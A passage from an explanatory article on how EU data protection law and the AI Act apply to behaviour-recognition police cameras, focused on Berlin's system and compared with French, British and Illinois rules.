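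This makes it easier to use stick figures in research, but it doesn't release operators from their legal obligations. A police force's own data doesn't become anonymous just because an outside laboratory couldn't identify anyone in it.

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to write its reading of the ruling into the GDPR by proposing a new definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) thought the change too fundamental for a package meant to cut red tape. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS also expressed what the National Law Review called "marked unease". Later that month, a leaked draft from the member states dropped the new definition (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). In October the member states agreed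 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so as of December 2026 the existing definition and the 2025 ruling apply.

### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates software by its intended use. It bans some uses and lists others as high-risk, and developers and operators of high-risk systems have many duties. Three of the Act's concepts are close to behaviour recognition.

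Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Police may not do this in real time in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. Identifying people this way in recordings afterwards is high-risk but not banned.

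Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their bodies or behaviour. The EU AI Act bans it when it is meant to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and treats it as high-risk for other sensitive or protected characteristics.

Emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act bans it at work and in schools, apart from medical and safety uses, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Its recitals exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness from this definition. They also exclude detecting an obvious gesture or movement, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion.

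On this wording, a system that detects a punch detects only a movement, while one that flags a man because he looks about to punch someone infers an intention. The second system could be high-risk even if it works from stick figures and can't identify anyone, because the AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the GDPR's condition that the data allow unique identification. Transport for London's choice at Willesden Green to detect raised arms instead of aggression would therefore matter in law if an EU operator made it.

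### What applies in December 2026

An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the Act's main list of high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

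| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
| Bans on inferring race, religion and similar traits from biometric data, and on emotion recognition at work and in schools | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, with exceptions for fighting crime | In force since August 2026 |
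| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification and several kinds of police software | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | Postponed to August 2028 |

A police force that wants to run face or gait recognition on last month's video must already comply with data protection law and the police law that governs it. Because of the delay, the AI Act's additional safeguards for these retrospective searches, including a requirement for approval when police search for a particular suspect, won't apply for another year.

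Data protection duties have not changed. Before an operator starts systematically monitoring a public place on a large scale, it has to assess the risks to the people it will film. Schrader asked for this assessment at the hearing in June. Oliver Türpe, the police's chief digital officer, told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that the police were still preparing it because they did not yet know exactly whose personal data they would process.

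### Whether Berlin's system is low-risk

Türpe also expected the system to count as low-risk under the AI Act. He reasoned that it could be high-risk at most, because Berlin's law excludes live remote biometric identification, and that the risk would be low because the law excludes even facial recognition. The police had assessed the general conditions but not yet the specific product.

His argument rules out one entry on the high-risk list, but some other entries don't require biometrics. One covers software used to dispatch emergency services, including the police, or to decide which calls they answer first. Müller said his system can supply the coordinates of an incident and so direct a patrol to it. If Berlin's system is meant to do that, it looks a lot like dispatch software.

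The police can reasonably answer that the software only reports an incident, as a caller to the emergency number does, and that an officer decides whether to send a patrol. But the entry also covers setting priorities. If the software ranks ten simultaneous alerts by urgency, the comparison with a caller no longer fits.

Another entry covers police software that profiles people while detecting or investigating crimes. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as behaviour or movements. Software that scores a man's arm movements as a possible assault arguably does this. The counter-argument is that it assesses an event lasting a few seconds and draws no wider conclusions about the man. That seems right for software that only detects a punch, but less so for a system that records how often the same person has set off alarms.

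"Low-risk" is a defensible prediction for software that only reports visible acts, but Türpe's reasons don't establish it. A careful assessment would have to check the software against each of the entries on dispatching, profiling and emotion recognition.

A high-risk label would change what the police have to document more than whether they may run the system. Developers of high-risk systems have to use suitable training data, state how accurate the system is and build in automatic logs. Public authorities that use such systems have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The label would make it harder to excuse a missing alarm log like Mannheim's. But it might not help soon, because the Act as first adopted gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing high-risk systems into line, and Berlin's has been running since October.

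### Necessity and proportionality

A system that passes all these tests can still be unlawful if it interferes too much with people's rights. Courts ask whether the system serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the interference.

In 2018 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police cameras that compare number plates with a list of wanted vehicles interfere with the rights of every driver they check, even when there is no match and the system deletes the plate at once. By the same logic, software that scores everyone's movements affects everyone on the square, including the thousands who set off no alarm. This doesn't make the software unlawful, but the police have to justify using it on all of them.

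They also have to justify each use separately. Berlin has one project for crime hot spots and another for guarding buildings such as embassies. The police president, Barbara Slowik Meisel, told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that almost 600 officers were tied up guarding buildings, and that the city could not maintain its level of security without technology. That is a strong argument for cameras outside an embassy, where few people have reason to climb the fence, but it does little to justify them at Kottbusser Tor, where, as Schrader pointed out, people visit doctors, lawyers and drug counsellors. Vasili Franco of the Greens, who sees some merit in using software to guard buildings, asked the city to concentrate on that.

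For Kottbusser Tor, the best evidence would be the number of serious assaults that the software finds and officers would have missed. If Hamburg's rate of false alarms held in Berlin, the police would struggle to show that the system helps enough. They would also have to explain why less intrusive versions wouldn't be enough, such as screens that stay blurred until an alarm, or cameras that run only at the hours when most assaults happen.

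### Where Berlin, France, Britain and Illinois draw the line

Berlin's law, in a sentence Martin Matz read out at the hearing, bans automated biometric remote identification, the use of the video to test or train programs for such identification, and official measures that the software triggers automatically. The ban covers more than faces, so software that identified people by gait would also break it. But the sentence doesn't limit which kinds of behaviour the software may look for.

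France's 2023 trial law did both. It barred the software from processing biometric data, recognising faces or linking automatically to other files of personal data. A government decree then named eight events that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in forbidden areas
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
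- overcrowding
- fires

The French list of events that cameras could detect did not include fights, so Hamburg's system, which detects them, would have been illegal in Paris. People can learn from such a list what the cameras react to, but ministers could have added to the French one without a new vote in parliament.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said in 2022 that the police could not use such cameras to detect offences unless a law specifically allowed it. It distinguished them from facial recognition but still saw a risk of widespread analysis of people in public. The trial's legal basis expired at the end of March 2025. Parliament voted to extend it to 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck the extension down in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the transport bill that contained it. The government then proposed a new trial, running until the end of 2027,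 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Games.

The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act but has kept the GDPR's definition of biometric data. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition. It proposed that the framework could also cover technology that infers people's emotions or actions from their bodies and movements. If it did, the same framework would cover behaviour recognition and identification, and a supplier could not avoid the rules by showing that its software identifies nobody.

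Illinois has one of the best-known biometric laws in the United States. It requires companies, but not government agencies, to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. Gait and build are not on the list, so a shopping centre in Chicago could follow a customer by build and walk without the consent it would need to scan the customer's face. California's privacy law for businesses, by contrast, mentions gait patterns that contain identifying information.

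### A gait used only to follow someone across a square

Software could measure a man's gait on one camera, use it to find him on the next three, and delete everything when he leaves the square, without anyone ever learning his name.

Data protection law covers software that distinguishes one person from everyone else. Such use very probably counts as biometric identification too. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video cameras describe a shop that wants to detect when a customer comes back or enters another area, for instance to keep showing the same advertisements. The board concluded that the shop would be using biometric data to identify the customer uniquely, even without a name. Police who did the same in a square would need to show that it was strictly necessary.

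The AI Act is less clear, because it requires a comparison with a reference database. A lawyer for the man could argue that his stored gait is a database with one entry. The police could reply that the term means a collection of records on people they already know. Berlin's ban raises the same question. Matz told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that the coalition wanted no movement profiles of innocent people, but the sentence he read out prohibits identifying people and doesn't mention following them.

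If the software followed the man by his red coat instead, the biometric rules would not apply, because a coat is not part of his body. Software that tracks people by their clothing can therefore avoid the strictest rules, even though its record of where someone went is just as complete and is still personal data.

### A fall alarm that reveals an illness

Health data get the same extra protection as biometric data used for identification, and a fall detector can produce them without recognising anyone. A single fall is weak evidence of illness, since healthy people fall too. Similarly, under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, footage that happens to show someone in a wheelchair is not health data in itself, but becomes health data if the operator uses it to work out something about the person's health. A care home clearly does this if it records five falls in a month under a resident's name and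 reviews her medication as a result.

The care home can usually rely on the exception for providing care, or on valid consent, whereas a railway has neither. The railway could rely on the exception for protecting someone's life, but only if that person is unable to consent, such as an unconscious passenger. It therefore has good reason to send the alarm, delete the clip after the incident and keep no history of who fell.

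The AI Act would not treat a plain fall alarm as emotion recognition. It could still be high-risk for other reasons, for instance if a developer sells it as a medical device that needs outside certification, or if it sets the order in which ambulances reach patients. A ban on biometrics would not protect the person who fell, because the most sensitive information here comes from the behaviour itself.

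### A detector that an update could turn into an identifier

The third case is a camera that detects falls today and could recognise people by their walk after a software update. The law treats this possibility differently depending on the legal question.

The EDPB includes reasonably foreseeable technical developments among the factors that decide whether someone is identifiable, and recommends that operators check again from time to time. Stick figures that are anonymous today because nobody can match them to a person may become personal data when gait recognition improves, so an operator that plans to keep them for ten years should take this into account now.

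Under the strict biometric rules and the AI Act, a system's legal treatment depends on its present use and intended purpose. A fall detector is not a remote identification system just because its cameras and processor are capable of identification. As soon as an operator adds identification, it needs a legal basis for the new purpose and has to review its risk assessment. An operator that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the developer's duties under the AI Act. If the police used the identification feature for live searches of a square, they would break the Act's ban unless an exception applied.

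These rules work only if someone notices the change, and people on the square can't see when a new version is installed. Berlin's law helps because it bans the training of programs for remote identification, an early step towards such an update, as well as their use. But it is an ordinary law that a later majority can repeal. Thorsten Weiß of the far-right AfD, which supports the cameras, complained at the hearing that the rules keep Berlin from using the technology's full potential, particularly for biometric recognition. If parliament agreed with him, the police would already have the cameras, the network and a month of recordings.
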